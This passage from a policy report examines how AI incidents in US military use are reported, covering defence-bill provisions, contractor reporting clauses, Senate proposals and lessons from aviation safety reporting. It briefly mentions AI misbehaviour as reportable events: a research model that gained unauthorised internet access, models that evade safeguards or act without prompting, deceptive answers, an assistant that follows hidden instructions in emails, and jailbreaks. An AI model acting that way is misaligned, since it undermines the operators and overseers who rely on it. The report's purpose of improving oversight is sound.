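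The new reporting rule on casualties is also narrow. For each AI incident that kills or injures a member of the Army, Navy, Marine Corps, Air Force or Space Force, the secretary must describe the system, the circumstances, the cause and any corrective action. The rule does not require the same detail about civilians, contractors or allied troops. If it had applied in 2003 and the Patriot had counted as AI, the secretary would have had to explain the death of the American F-18 pilot but not those of the two British airmen. The committee covered the Minab school in a separate section, which requires a report on that one investigation.

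The committee did not change the procedure or the promise about "that report alone". Wiley had published its warning on June 2, two days before the committee was due to debate the bill. The House passed its bill on July 22, according to the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026). Whether members changed the reporting programme on the floor is unconfirmed.

The U.S. Senate's *An original bill to authorize appropriations for fiscal year 2027* (2026) has many AI sections, but none has the House programme's title. The repository of failures and near misses that the Arms Control Association described is presumably part of a broader section. Another section, mainly about the security of large AI contractors, would give a contractor 72 hours to notify the secretary of an acute national security risk, the kind of deadline that the House left out. The secretary would then have to pass the notice promptly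 to named offices, including the contracting officer, the Pentagon's chief AI office and US Cyber Command, and inform both armed services committees within seven days.

The two approaches could work together. The Senate's approach would send a few serious warnings quickly from companies to named officials, while the House's would collect many smaller events from the whole force and look for patterns. An operator's near miss at sea would fit only in the House programme or the Senate's repository.

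On December 8, 2026, negotiators released a compromise text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). It is unconfirmed whether the text includes the House reporting programme, so the procedure described above should be treated as a proposal, not as law. Other measures from the same package of amendments are a poor guide because their results were mixed. The compromise includes a pilot project on automated security monitoring for AI systems. Another pilot project, on technology to prove which person authorised a consequential action, is missing from the part of the bill where the House had put it, though negotiators may have moved it. If negotiators dropped both the House programme and the Senate repository, a crew with an AI near miss will still have to choose between the accident, cyber and equipment channels.

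## What contractors report to the military

The crew of a patrol boat can report only what happens on that boat. The contractor that built the boat's classifier, or the developer that trained the model inside it, may already have seen the same fault in a test or heard about it from another customer. American defence contracts require companies to report some problems, but the people who wrote those rules had hackers and faulty parts in mind, and unexpected model behaviour often fits neither description.

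### Duties in existing contracts

The best-known duty, to report cyber incidents, comes from the Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement (DFARS), which adds the Pentagon's requirements to the government's general contracting rules. Under DFARS's *Safeguarding Covered Defense Information and Cyber Incident Reporting* (2024), a contractor must report a cyber incident within 72 hours of discovering it, keep copies of the affected systems for at least 90 days, and give investigators further access if they ask. According to MSLaw Blog's *DoD Reorganizes Cybersecurity Clauses in Follow up to FAR ‘Overhaul’*, the Pentagon kept the clause when it rewrote its rules in February 2026, but the clause does not apply to contracts solely for off-the-shelf commercial products.

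A cyber incident here means actions taken through computer networks that compromise or could harm an information system or its data. The definition doesn't strictly require a human attacker, so if an AI agent in a contractor's office emailed restricted drawings to a stranger, the company would probably have to report it. But the clause mainly protects contractors' unclassified systems that hold sensitive defence information. A Navy classifier that mistakes a fishing boat for a missile boat has not compromised such a system, and neither has a language model that invents an order on a classified military network.

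The Government-Industry Data Exchange Program (GIDEP) is more like a pool of AI reports. Agencies and companies use it to share warnings about bad parts. The Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the general rules for federal purchasing, requires some contractors to check these warnings and add their own. FAR's *Reporting Nonconforming Items* (2024) gives them 60 days to report a purchased item that is counterfeit, or a "common item" with a serious defect. A common item is one with several uses, such as a bolt that fits both trucks and aircraft. A widely used AI model creates the same kind of risk, because one fault can reach many buyers.

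The details of the GIDEP clause suit models much less well. Suppose a contractor buys an image-recognition model, installs it in patrol boats and finds that it fails in haze. A reportable defect must be a "nonconformance", which normally means a failure to meet the contract's requirements, so the contractor might have nothing to report unless the contract mentioned haze. The developer would have no duty to report either, because the clause covers items a company bought, and the developer trained the model itself. The clause also exempts defective items that the maker has released to only one customer. A contractor might rely on this exemption if the developer had adjusted a shared model for that one buyer, even if the fault was in the shared part.

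The clause probably doesn't apply to most general-purpose models. Under FAR's *Reporting Nonconforming Items* (2026), contracting officers must leave it out when they buy commercial products and services through the usual procedures for such purchases. The Pentagon has used a revised version of this part of the FAR since February, so its newer contracts may differ. Even where the clause applies, 60 days is a long time to allow for reporting. The Patriot Project Office received the Israeli data only two weeks before the attack at Dhahran.

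A less familiar duty, in DFARS's *Notification of Potential Safety Issues* (2023), comes closest to covering unexpected behaviour. A contractor has 72 hours to notify the Pentagon of deficiencies that may cause death, serious injury, the loss of a weapon system or more than $1 million in property damage. It must follow up with written details within five working days, including which other items may have the fault. The Department of Defense's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 46* keeps this duty for commercial products that are part of a larger system.

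The safety clause lists "deficiencies" separately from nonconformances, so it may cover a product that meets its specification but is still dangerous. It would then cover a classifier that could lead a crew to fire on fishermen. A language model used in a headquarters is a harder case, because the company would have to foresee how an intelligence source invented by the model could lead to a death. The notice goes only to two contracting officers, the one who agreed the contract and the one who administers it. They may not know who else uses the same model, and the clause itself does not require them to warn anyone.

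### Two Senate proposals

S. 4656, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced in the U.S. Senate on June 2, 2026, would create a reporting duty specifically for AI. It mainly covers security breaches and concerning model behaviour. The Pentagon would have to include a reporting clause in new AI contracts starting 30 days after the bill became law, and add it to existing ones within 90 days.

The clause would bind companies that develop or provide a "frontier" model, meaning a general-purpose or other large model that the defence secretary has designated as significant for national security. A company that made only small classifiers for patrol boats would probably be exempt. But once a company supplied one designated model, it would have to report covered incidents involving any AI system it had developed, hosted or provided. Unlike both DFARS clauses, the bill does not expressly require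 contractors to pass the duty down to subcontractors. A developer whose model reaches the Pentagon inside another company's product might therefore argue that the other company is responsible for reporting.

Contractors would have 72 hours to report theft of a model's weights, foreign attempts to obtain sensitive information, supply-chain compromises and tampering. They would have seven days to report vulnerabilities and concerning behaviour. The secretary could add other kinds of incident, but the bill sets no deadline for those, so guidance would have to set one.

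Each report would have to cover the following, as far as the company knew it at the time:

- what happened, when it happened and when the company discovered it
- which model, system or environment it affected
- how the compromise, misuse or other problem came about, if known or suspected
- whether anyone had accessed or altered the weights, training data, instructions, source code or safety systems
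- the actual or possible effect on the Pentagon's missions, users and decisions
- what the company had done about it, and whether it had told any other federal agency

The list does not specifically require activity logs or the exact model version, though the secretary could ask for both. Companies would send updates as they learned more.

Reports would go first to the under secretary for research and engineering. The secretary would then pass them to the contracting officer, the Pentagon's chief AI, information and acquisition offices, the National Security Agency's AI Security Center and US Cyber Command. The secretary could add other federal bodies, but the bill does not mention allied governments. Both armed services committees in Congress would have to be notified within seven days of the first report, or of the Pentagon discovering an incident itself. The bill sets no deadline for passing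 the report to anyone else, including the units using the model.

Gillibrand and Senator Jim Banks proposed a second bill in October, the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act of 2026. As Vincent reported, it would apply to companies with Pentagon AI deals worth $100 million or more, subject to some other conditions. The secretary would have 180 days to write the regulations. Companies would have to disclose their security practices, who can access their models' weights, suspected incidents, and past cases in which a model evaded safeguards or acted without prompting. They would have to certify at least every 90 days that this information was still accurate and complete.

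A company's size is a poor guide to how dangerous its software is. The threshold would cover the contracts worth up to $200 million each that the Pentagon announced in 2025, if contracts were counted at their maximum value. But L3Harris's paused contract for drone boat software, worth nearly $20 million, would fall far short on its own.

Both bills give companies seven days to report, but the seven days may start at different times. Under the Banks-Gillibrand bill, they begin when a company discovers that a problem is material, while under S. 4656 they can begin when it discovers behaviour that a reasonable person would think likely to be material. If a developer noticed deceptive answers on March 1 and decided on March 20 that they were material, its report would be due on March 27 under the Banks-Gillibrand bill, but possibly on March 8 under S. 4656. The earlier deadline is better for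 anyone using the model, although the first report would contain more guesswork.

| Duty | What a company must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber clause | Network actions that harm or threaten certain systems or data | 72 hours |
| Safety clause | Deficiencies that may cause serious harm | 72 hours, with written details in five working days |
| GIDEP clause | Counterfeit or seriously defective purchased items | 60 days |
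| S. 4656 (proposed) | Theft, tampering and similar breaches | 72 hours |
| S. 4656 (proposed) | Vulnerabilities and concerning behaviour | 7 days |
| Banks-Gillibrand (proposed) | National security incidents, such as theft of weights | 72 hours |
| Banks-Gillibrand (proposed) | Material vulnerabilities and worrying behaviour | 7 days |

S. 4656 went to the Senate Armed Services Committee on the day Gillibrand introduced it, and there is no public sign that either bill has passed on its own. The committee's defence bill contained a similar 72-hour reporting duty for acute national security risks. The committee did not mention AI reporting when it announced December's compromise bill, and it is unconfirmed whether the text includes any of these duties. The House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which Representative Ronny Jackson offered in June, would have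 the Pentagon write voluntary guidance on insider threats for AI contractors. It is also unconfirmed whether the amendment was adopted.

State laws are unlikely to fill the gap. California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and starting January 1, 2027, New York's RAISE Act will give them 72 hours (The Paypers, 2026, *New York RAISE Act*), but these reports go to state authorities rather than the Pentagon. California's definition of catastrophic risk also excludes lawful activity by the federal government, an exclusion that would cover most military use.

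### Reasons to stay silent

A report creates a dated record that a company knew about a fault. If the fault later kills someone, lawyers for the family or the government will want to see that record. Existing rules give companies only limited protection. A notice under the safety clause is not an admission of responsibility, but it does not release the company from liability. The GIDEP clause protects companies from civil lawsuits over reports of counterfeit electronic parts, but not over reports of other defects. The reporting section of S. 4656 has no liability protection.

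Companies have the same worry about sharing information on cyberattacks, and Congress has addressed it with temporary liability protections. *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes a campaign by banks, utilities and other industries to extend these protections to 2035. A stopgap measure kept them in force only until December 11. Even if Congress renews them, they would be of little use to a company whose model failed without an attack.

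Trade secrets are another obstacle. The FAR bars companies from including them in GIDEP reports. This rule hardly matters for a cracked bolt, since other buyers need only the part number and a description of the crack. But the cause of a model's fault may lie in its training data, which developers guard closely. S. 4656 would allow fuller reports and require the secretary to protect any secrets in them. However, a company will trust that protection less as more people receive the report, especially if some of them work with its competitors.

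Contractors' most direct worry is losing business, because the customer that receives the report also decides whether to renew the contract. Suppose two developers each find ten serious faults in a year. One reports all ten, and the other reports only three, all already fixed. An official comparing the records could easily conclude that the second company had the safer model. The House's reporting programme would bar the Pentagon from punishing a company for a report alone, but it would not stop officials from preferring the supplier that reported fewer faults.

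A duty to report unexpected behaviour once a company discovers it can also discourage companies from looking for it. A developer that tests its model for deception every week will have more to report than one that tests once a year. The reporting section of S. 4656 does not require companies to run any particular tests. The Banks-Gillibrand bill's regular certification might help a little, since a company that has to sign a statement that its reporting is complete has some reason to check first. But certification could also lead lawyers to insist on statements too vague to prove false.

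*New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD*, by the law firm Wiley, warns that broad reporting duties could lead contractors to hold back unfinished models. This is plausible, and it would be a real loss because faults are usually cheapest to fix before a model enters service. But Wiley advises government contractors and offered no data for its prediction. Companies that disclose voluntarily can also choose to reveal the faults that make them look careful and keep quiet about the ones that might lose them a sale. BAE Systems, for instance, did not tell the British Ministry of Defence how much of the Nimrod's safety case was unfinished. Wiley's argument is strongest for prototypes. Once troops depend on a model, its supplier can no longer avoid scrutiny by holding it back, and the case for a firm duty to report is much better.

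Even a developer willing to report faults may fail to do so because it cannot see how the military uses its model. Anthropic told a federal court that it lacks this visibility for Claude on classified networks. S. 4656 would require such a developer to assess how a fault affects military missions, but the developer could do little more than guess. If the Pentagon discovered a fault on a classified network, the bill would require the secretary to notify Congress but not the developer, which might be able to explain the fault.

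If the developer and the military don't share their error rates, each could have only part of the evidence. Suppose a model invents a source in one of every 1,000 summaries during its developer's tests, but in one of every 50 summaries of military intelligence reports. The developer would see a low error rate and have no reason to investigate. Officers would see the higher rate but might assume it was normal for the model. Comparing the two rates would show that something about the military documents was causing the model to invent more sources.

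### Events inside the developer

Some important events happen before a model reaches any customer. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in *Managing frontier AI risk* that it had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited internet access. OpenAI is one of eight companies the Pentagon cleared for classified networks in May. It may have told the Pentagon about the event privately, but it is unclear whether its contract would have required it to.

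The existing clauses probably would not require a report. The cyber clause would apply only if the event affected sensitive defence information or certain critical services, and a research system may have no connection to either. The GIDEP and safety clauses concern products for the government. S. 4656 would go further because its reporting duty also covers models that a company has developed but not sold to the Pentagon. A research model that reached the internet without permission could count as "unauthorized autonomous action", which the company would have to report within seven days if it was material. If the model had tried to reach systems that held its own weights, the deadline would be 72 hours. The pause would not be a covered incident, but the company would have to describe it as part of its response.

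A military customer has good reason to ask about failures in anything that a contractor's research models share with the model in service, such as training methods, monitoring software or access controls. If a faulty access control let a research model onto the internet, for example, the same control might also be protecting a model on a military network. The customer does not need to know about every strange result in the laboratory.

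The Pentagon might also miss a fault that a commercial customer found. Suppose a bank discovers that its AI assistant follows hidden instructions in emails, and the developer quietly fixes the problem. Under the White House's June memorandum, the Pentagon should hear about the fix if it materially changes the military version, but the developer might describe it only as a security improvement. A headquarters that had used the faulty version for six months would not know to check its old emails.

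Outside auditors could uncover some of these events. Reuters reported on December 3 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had made voluntary commitments to the White House to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Four of the eight companies cleared for classified networks in May are not among them: Amazon Web Services, Microsoft, Oracle and Reflection. An audit would help a military customer only if somebody passed on the findings.

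### Sharing among developers

Developers have a channel of their own in the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists three kinds of information that it handles:

- exploitable flaws in models, such as "jailbreaks", which are prompts that defeat a model's safeguards
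- threats from people who try to steal or manipulate models
- capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as help with advanced cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction

A new jailbreak would fit the first category, and a warning about it could reach several military suppliers at once. A classifier that performs badly in haze would not clearly fit any category. The Forum has no role in mandatory incident reporting, so sharing a flaw there would not notify the Pentagon.

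At a NIST workshop in May, the Frontier Model Forum warned governments against designing sharing arrangements that accidentally trigger reporting duties. Under S. 4656, for example, a developer that heard about a jailbreak from another developer might test its own model, find the same weakness and have seven days to report it. Its lawyers might therefore prefer that it not receive such warnings. The problem is real, although the Forum's members have an interest in keeping reporting duties narrow. Congress could reduce the problem by giving companies extra time to check warnings from competitors.

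The Forum also cautioned against deadlines too short for thorough analysis. This objection applies more to requiring a full explanation within 72 hours than to requiring an early notice. S. 4656 largely meets it, because companies would only have to report what they know at the time and provide updates later.

Companies that compete for the same contracts may also worry that regular private exchanges will look like collusion. According to the Congressional Record, Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks proposed an amendment on collaboration over AI security risks for the Senate's defence bill. Its definitions begin with antitrust law, which suggests that it was partly meant to protect companies from such accusations. The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), introduced on July 23, has a very similar title. Such protection would make it easier for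 developers to warn one another, but they would still need a separate way to report to the military, and export controls could limit what they told an ally.

### The Anthropic dispute

Every reporting arrangement depends on some trust between supplier and customer, which can break down, as it did between Anthropic and the Pentagon. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions and designated the company a supply-chain risk. The Next Web (2026) reported that a federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one on September 25, and that Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case in October. In August, a federal court in California had ruled that a parallel designation under another law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech, according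 to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

The dispute began with the terms of use, so it is not evidence that the Pentagon punishes companies for reporting faults, but it may still make other suppliers wary of reporting them. If a developer that dislikes one military use of its model reported that the model performed badly at that task, officials might suspect it of trying to restrict the use by other means, even if the finding was sound. A cautious supplier might therefore send the test results only if a contract required them. A mandatory report would make that suspicion less likely, because the company would not have chosen whether to send it.

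The appeals court's majority also accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. Anthropic had denied having that ability on classified networks. Whoever was right, being able to inspect and repair a deployed model helps a developer explain faults when reporting incidents, but the same access could let it change or disable the model during a war.

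The military could give a developer's cleared engineers saved logs and an isolated copy of the model instead of access to the live system. The engineers could study the fault and propose a repair, which government testers could check before any unit installed it. This would be slower than a direct fix and would need to be planned in advance, since few engineers have the necessary clearances. It would fail if relations had become so bad that the Pentagon would not share the logs or the company would not send its engineers.

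## Lessons from aviation safety reporting

Crews and contractors have reason to keep quiet about a fault if the office that receives their report can also punish them or cancel their contract. Civil aviation faced the same problem in the 1970s. It now collects voluntary reports, compulsory reports, accident investigation findings and recordings of ordinary flights through separate channels, each with its own rules about who may use the information.

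### Voluntary reports to NASA

On December 1, 1974, TWA Flight 514 flew into a mountaintop in Virginia while approaching Dulles Airport, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended to 1,800 feet too soon. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) recounts that six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline told its own pilots, but no system existed for telling pilots at other airlines.

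The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American civil aviation, started its own reporting programme in May 1975, according to a timeline from NASA (2023). Within a year it had asked NASA to run a new one. AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program* quotes the FAA's explanation that its "regulatory and enforcement roles" would have discouraged people from trusting the programme. NASA researches aviation but cannot fine an airline or suspend a pilot's licence. The new programme, the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), opened on April 15, 1976. The FAA pays for it and grants immunity to the people who use it, and NASA manages it.

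A pilot who misreads a cockpit display, descends 400 feet below the assigned altitude and climbs back can send NASA a form describing what happened. NASA (2021) explained in a briefing that two expert analysts read every report within three to five days. They look for urgent hazards and try to match the report with other accounts of the same event, perhaps from a controller who saw the aircraft descend. An analyst may phone the pilot with questions. NASA then removes the names of people and companies and any other identifying details, codes the report and can add it to a public database. The pilot gets back the part of the form with their name, stamped with the date, as proof that they reported.

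If the display seems to be confusing people, NASA can send an alert to the manufacturer or the FAA. Analysts can propose an alert at any stage, from the first reading to the phone call, so an urgent warning does not have to wait for the coding (NASA, 2013). But NASA cannot order anyone to act on an alert.

ASRS received about 400 reports a month in its early days and now generally receives more than 10,000. By April 2026 it had taken in over 2.3 million reports and issued over 8,150 alerts, or roughly one alert for every 280 reports. February 2026 was a fairly quiet month, with 36 alerts and these reports:

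| Who reported | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Airline and air taxi pilots | 4,695 | 53% |
| Private and other general aviation pilots | 1,418 | 16% |
| Flight attendants | 1,302 | 15% |
| Military and other | 672 | 8% |
| Air traffic controllers | 266 | 3% |
| Mechanics | 260 | 3% |
| Dispatchers | 233 | 3% |

The immunity has limits. The FAA may not use a report, or anything it learns from one, to discipline the person who sent it, although it may prove the same violation from other evidence, such as radar recordings. It then puts the violation on record but waives the fine or suspension if the pilot meets all of these conditions:

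- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident or evidence that the pilot was unfit to fly.
- The FAA had not found the pilot in violation of its rules in the previous five years.
- The pilot can prove that they sent NASA a written report within ten days of the violation, or of learning about it.

Reports of crimes and accidents get no protection, and NASA forwards them to the authorities with names attached. But the aviation rule still protects people better than the House's proposed programme for military AI, which would allow a report's contents to be used as evidence. If a patrol boat's operator admitted to approving a classifier's label without checking it, and nobody had fired a weapon, the aviation rule would keep the admission itself out of a disciplinary case.

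### Investigations and flight recorders

Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty on international civil aviation, sets out a separate process for accidents. The reference article *Safety Occurrence Investigation* explains that the state where an accident happens must investigate it or delegate the investigation. The investigation's only purpose is to prevent further accidents. The states where the aircraft was registered, designed and built, and where its operator is based, may each send a representative, with the manufacturer's engineers as advisers. Investigators should produce a preliminary report within 30 days and a final one within a year if possible.

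Airlines therefore know in advance which countries may take part in an investigation. But the convention excludes military aircraft, so it gave Britain no right to join the American investigation of the 2003 Tornado shootdown. NATO does have its own flight safety agreements.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 996/2010* (2010) puts Annex 13 into European law and places accident and incident investigations under an independent authority. It reserves certain records for safety work, including witnesses' identities, investigators' notes, draft reports, cockpit recordings and flight recorder data. This protection is broader than the American military's safety privilege, which does not cover factual evidence such as flight data. Neither protection is absolute. In Europe, a court or other competent authority can order disclosure if it decides that the benefit outweighs the harm to future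 investigations.

Reporting less serious events can also be compulsory. Under the European Union's 2014 rules on aviation occurrences, pilots, controllers, engineers and others have 72 hours to report events on a published list. Their employers then have another 72 hours to tell the national authority.

Airliners carry two protected recorders, one for flight data and one for cockpit sound. They preserve evidence well in a crash, but after a near miss they can lose it because they keep running. In January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 MAX 9 in flight. The crew landed safely, but nobody cut power to the voice recorder in time, and it recorded over the event on its two-hour loop. Congress has since required airliners to move to 25-hour recorders. A patrol boat that nearly fires on a fishing boat and then continues its patrol could overwrite its images of the incident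 in the same way.

### Pooled data and the measured gains

Many airlines also download data from ordinary flights and use software to search it for signs of danger, such as a terrain warning or an approach that is too fast. Suppose one in 200 flights into an airport sets off a terrain warning. An airline with 300 flights there a year would see one or two warnings and might blame the pilots. If ten such airlines pooled their data, they would see about 15, and analysts would probably look at the route instead. This method works even if nobody notices the problem or is willing to report it.

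The FAA's *Out Front on Airline Safety* traces this approach to the Commercial Aviation Safety Team, which the FAA and the industry formed in 1997 to find risks before they led to accidents. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, count at least eight voluntary FAA reporting programmes for different groups of workers. They also cite a study of collisions between wildlife and airliners, which estimated that the FAA's systems captured 91% of them. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports and added details to another 7% from other sources.

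Flying has become much safer over the same period. *The Safety Paradox* (Searle, 2026), by the safety director of the airline association IATA, reports one accident per 268,703 flights in 2005 and one per 760,000 in 2025, a fall of about 65% in the accident rate. The Flight Safety Foundation cites figures from the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, showing that US airlines had 71 fatal accidents in 1983–2000 and 23 in 2001–2017.

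It is hard to tell how much of this improvement came from reporting, and NASA calls the number of accidents prevented "unknowable". The total number of accidents hardly changed between the two periods, although airlines were flying more. It was about 568 in the earlier period, when the 71 fatal accidents were 12.5% of the total, and about 561 in the later one, when the 23 were 4.1%. Much of the fall in fatal accidents therefore came from a smaller share of accidents being fatal. Reports may have helped with that, but so did better engines, terrain-warning equipment and cabins that burn less easily. Rowan Powel of the European regulator EASA calls reporting "enormously effective" but only "part of the story" (Powel, in *AI and Data 4 Safety*).

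The number of reports does not measure safety. AVweb's *NASA Says ASRS Record Numbers Reflect ‘Healthy Safety Culture’* reports that NASA called the record numbers in 2023 a sign of "a healthy safety culture". That may well be right, since people report more when they trust the system, but more flights or more hazards would also increase the number. Similarly, a military that received twice as many AI reports as last year could not tell from the number alone why it had risen.

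The stronger evidence comes from two changes that ASRS reports contributed to: a 1981 rule against unnecessary cockpit conversation during critical stages of flight, and the development of collision-avoidance equipment. Investigators can also learn from events that ended well. The National Academies' *An Assessment of NASA's National Aviation Operations Monitoring Service* (2009) gives the example of an engine that fails during take-off. Investigators who study the crews that reacted in time may be able to train the others. An armed force could similarly learn a good deal from lookouts who catch a classifier's mistakes.

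### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX show that these mechanisms can achieve little when a manufacturer does not disclose enough and a regulator acts too late. The aircraft had an automated function called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that it was too high. MCAS used hand-written rules, not AI. It relied on one sensor at a time, could activate repeatedly, and did not appear in the manual Boeing gave pilots.

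On October 28, 2018, a sensor on a Lion Air 737 MAX gave false readings, and the flight-control software MCAS repeatedly forced the nose down. The crew regained control by switching off the motor that MCAS used. In the maintenance log, they reported wrong airspeed and altitude readings and a warning light, but not the stall warning that had shaken the control column for most of the flight, or how they had stopped the nose from dropping. Engineers worked on the listed symptoms and returned the aircraft to service. The next morning it crashed into the Java Sea with a different crew, killing 189 people.

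The formal system then moved quite quickly. Within ten days Boeing and the FAA had told airlines which emergency checklist to use, and Indonesian investigators published a preliminary report within a month. The Dallas Morning News later found at least five complaints about the aircraft from American pilots in the public ASRS database. One captain called the manual "inadequate and almost criminally insufficient". Some pilots described the nose dropping while the autopilot was on, so their complaints did not concern MCAS, which does not operate then.

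In December the FAA estimated that without a fix, the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency assumed that warned pilots would recognise the problem in time, so it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. On March 10, 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed after MCAS responded to another false reading, killing 157 people. Following the checklist, the crew had switched off the motor, but they could not move the tail by hand at that speed and turned the motor back on.

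As at Dhahran, the responsible office knew about the fault and had a software fix on the way. The warning was much better than the one at Dhahran because it told people what to do. But pilots had to pick out one fault among several alarms within seconds, and the remedy then had to work. After the first crash, someone with the authority to ground the fleet needed to do so. More reports would probably not have helped.

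The main problem before the first crash was that Boeing had not told most pilots about MCAS, so they could not report that it had misbehaved. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) contrasts the industry's strong safety culture with Boeing's, which it blames for irresponsible decisions and unsafe designs. A military user could be in a similar position to those pilots. If a developer added an undisclosed filter that removed some intelligence reports before a language model summarised them, an officer might report a poor summary but could not report a fault in the filter. Operators need to know which automated functions exist, though not necessarily how each one works.

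### Where military AI differs

Airliners change slowly. Airlines may fly the same type for decades, so a report from its first year can still protect passengers in its twentieth. In the earlier example, five allies pooling their reports could expect to see a certain fault once a year between them. If the developer replaced the model every three months and each version had different faults, they could expect only 0.25 sightings before the faulty version disappeared, and the chance of at least two would be under 3%. The contrast with aviation is smaller if faults carry over between versions, as they often will when the training data stays the same. Aviation has not fully solved this problem either, since the 737 MAX was an update of a 1960s design.

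Pilots also have a personal stake in safety that remote operators lack. A pilot who reports a confusing approach may have to fly it again next week. An operator who controls a drone boat from shore is in no physical danger if it hits a fishing boat, and the fishermen who are in danger have no way to file a report. Pilots and flight attendants filed 84% of ASRS reports in February, but this does not prove that danger motivates them, because those groups are large and controllers have other programmes to report to. Pilots may also report because they fear losing their licence and reporting gives them some immunity, which an armed force could also offer its remote operators.

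Reporting could also take less effort. Gizmodo's *Flying Is Safe Thanks to Data and Cooperation* proposes a button on every AI interface that would send a bad result both to the company and to a body modelled on the Commercial Aviation Safety Team. The button would suit an assistant in a headquarters, where the software could attach the model version and the prompt automatically, but it would be less useful for a drone boat because the operator may not see anything wrong on the screen.

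Secrecy is probably the largest difference between aviation and military reporting. ASRS publishes a newsletter that typically gets over 1.5 million reads a year, and anyone can search its database. An enemy could use a similar database of military AI faults as a list of weaknesses. A military could sometimes warn its units without explaining the fault. For example, an instruction to restart the Patriot every eight hours would have protected crews while revealing little, although a warning not to rely on the classifier in haze would reveal to an enemy when to attack.

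Secrecy could also reduce the number of reports. *Trusting the Process* (Pierobon, 2026) argues that voluntary reporting depends on people believing that their reports will get a meaningful response. An operator who never hears what happened to a report, because the answer is classified above their clearance, may not file another.

Removing names would protect military reporters less than it protects airline crews. There are thousands of airline flights a day, and one altitude error looks much like another. If only four boats carry a certain classifier, a commander could identify the crew from the date, the sea area and the model version. NASA could delete an airline's name without losing the lesson, but investigators need the model version to find out who else is at risk. A military reporting system might have to keep the full record in an office outside the chain of command and send commanders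 only the warning.

Finally, aviation has had a century to learn its common types of failure. Its analysts can code a report as a runway incursion or an altitude error, and other analysts will understand the term. Reports about AI will include events that nobody has a category for yet. ASRS partly addresses this problem by including a narrative in the reporter's own words. An analyst who recognises a new problem can search old narratives for it, which would be impossible if the form had only boxes to tick. But a narrative can still omit useful details that the crew didn't think to include, as the Lion Air log entry shows.

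### Separating reports from liability

*Incident Reporting and Investigation under the AI Act* (Chatzipanagiotis, 2026) applies the aviation approach to AI under the European Union's main AI law. According to *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), Chatzipanagiotis argues that the EU could substantially improve its incident reporting by separating reports from liability and creating independent investigative authorities. Ansari adds that unless operators, regulators and investigators are separate institutions, operators tend to suppress reports or regulators tend to politicise them.

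Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to market surveillance authorities. Draft guidance from the European Commission (2025) gives these reports several purposes, including early warning and holding providers accountable. Wei and Heim found that few reporting systems combine these two goals, because the prospect of a fine deters the people whose reports would be most informative. They suggest a separate system for each goal. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by the law firm act legal, notes the Commission's position that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. This protection is weaker than the American rule for pilots because it does not stop an authority from using the facts in the report.

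*Catastrophic Liability* (2025) draws nearly the opposite lesson from aviation: that its safety standards grew out of past failures and support strong liability for AI developers. The two positions can be reconciled, because a reporting system can protect people who report honestly without protecting the company from the consequences of a bad design. ASRS gives individuals limited immunity from the regulator, but bereaved families can still sue an airline or manufacturer, and prosecutors can still bring charges. In 2021, Boeing agreed to pay over $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge over the 737 MAX.

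The AI Act exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, so Chatzipanagiotis's argument applies to armed forces only by analogy. Several differences weaken the analogy, the first being that soldiers use force deliberately. The law of war requires states to investigate and prosecute suspected war crimes, and a confidential report about a strike on a school cannot replace such an investigation or prosecution. Aviation's own exclusions suggest a limit on immunity. A crew that nearly fired on fishermen could receive immunity for an honest report, while a strike that killed them would go to a legal investigation, with any safety investigation kept separate.

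Another objection is that broad immunity could undermine military discipline by preventing a commander from removing an operator who repeatedly approves labels without looking. The FAA's conditions for its waiver mostly meet this concern because they exclude deliberate violations, evidence of unfitness, and anyone with a violation in the past five years. An armed force would also have to decide what counts as inadvertent in combat, when an operator might skip a check because there are only seconds to act.

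The case for shielding companies is weaker than the case for shielding operators. American military suppliers already face less liability than Boeing did. In *Boyle v. United Technologies Corp.* (1988), the Supreme Court protected contractors from certain lawsuits over design defects if the government had approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the supplier had warned the government about dangers that only the supplier knew of. The last condition gives suppliers a reason to disclose dangers, which a blanket promise that reports carry no liability might remove. However, the defence may not protect developers of general-purpose models, because the government buys such models largely as they are and may never have approved a precise specification.

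A military reporting system would also be harder to make independent. NASA could take over the aviation reporting system from the FAA because it already employed aviation researchers and had no part in enforcement. A military equivalent would need people who understand AI models, are cleared to read secret logs, and have no say in promotions, purchases or operations. Even Britain's Defence Safety Authority is part of the ministry that buys and uses the equipment.

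## Lessons from nuclear safety reporting

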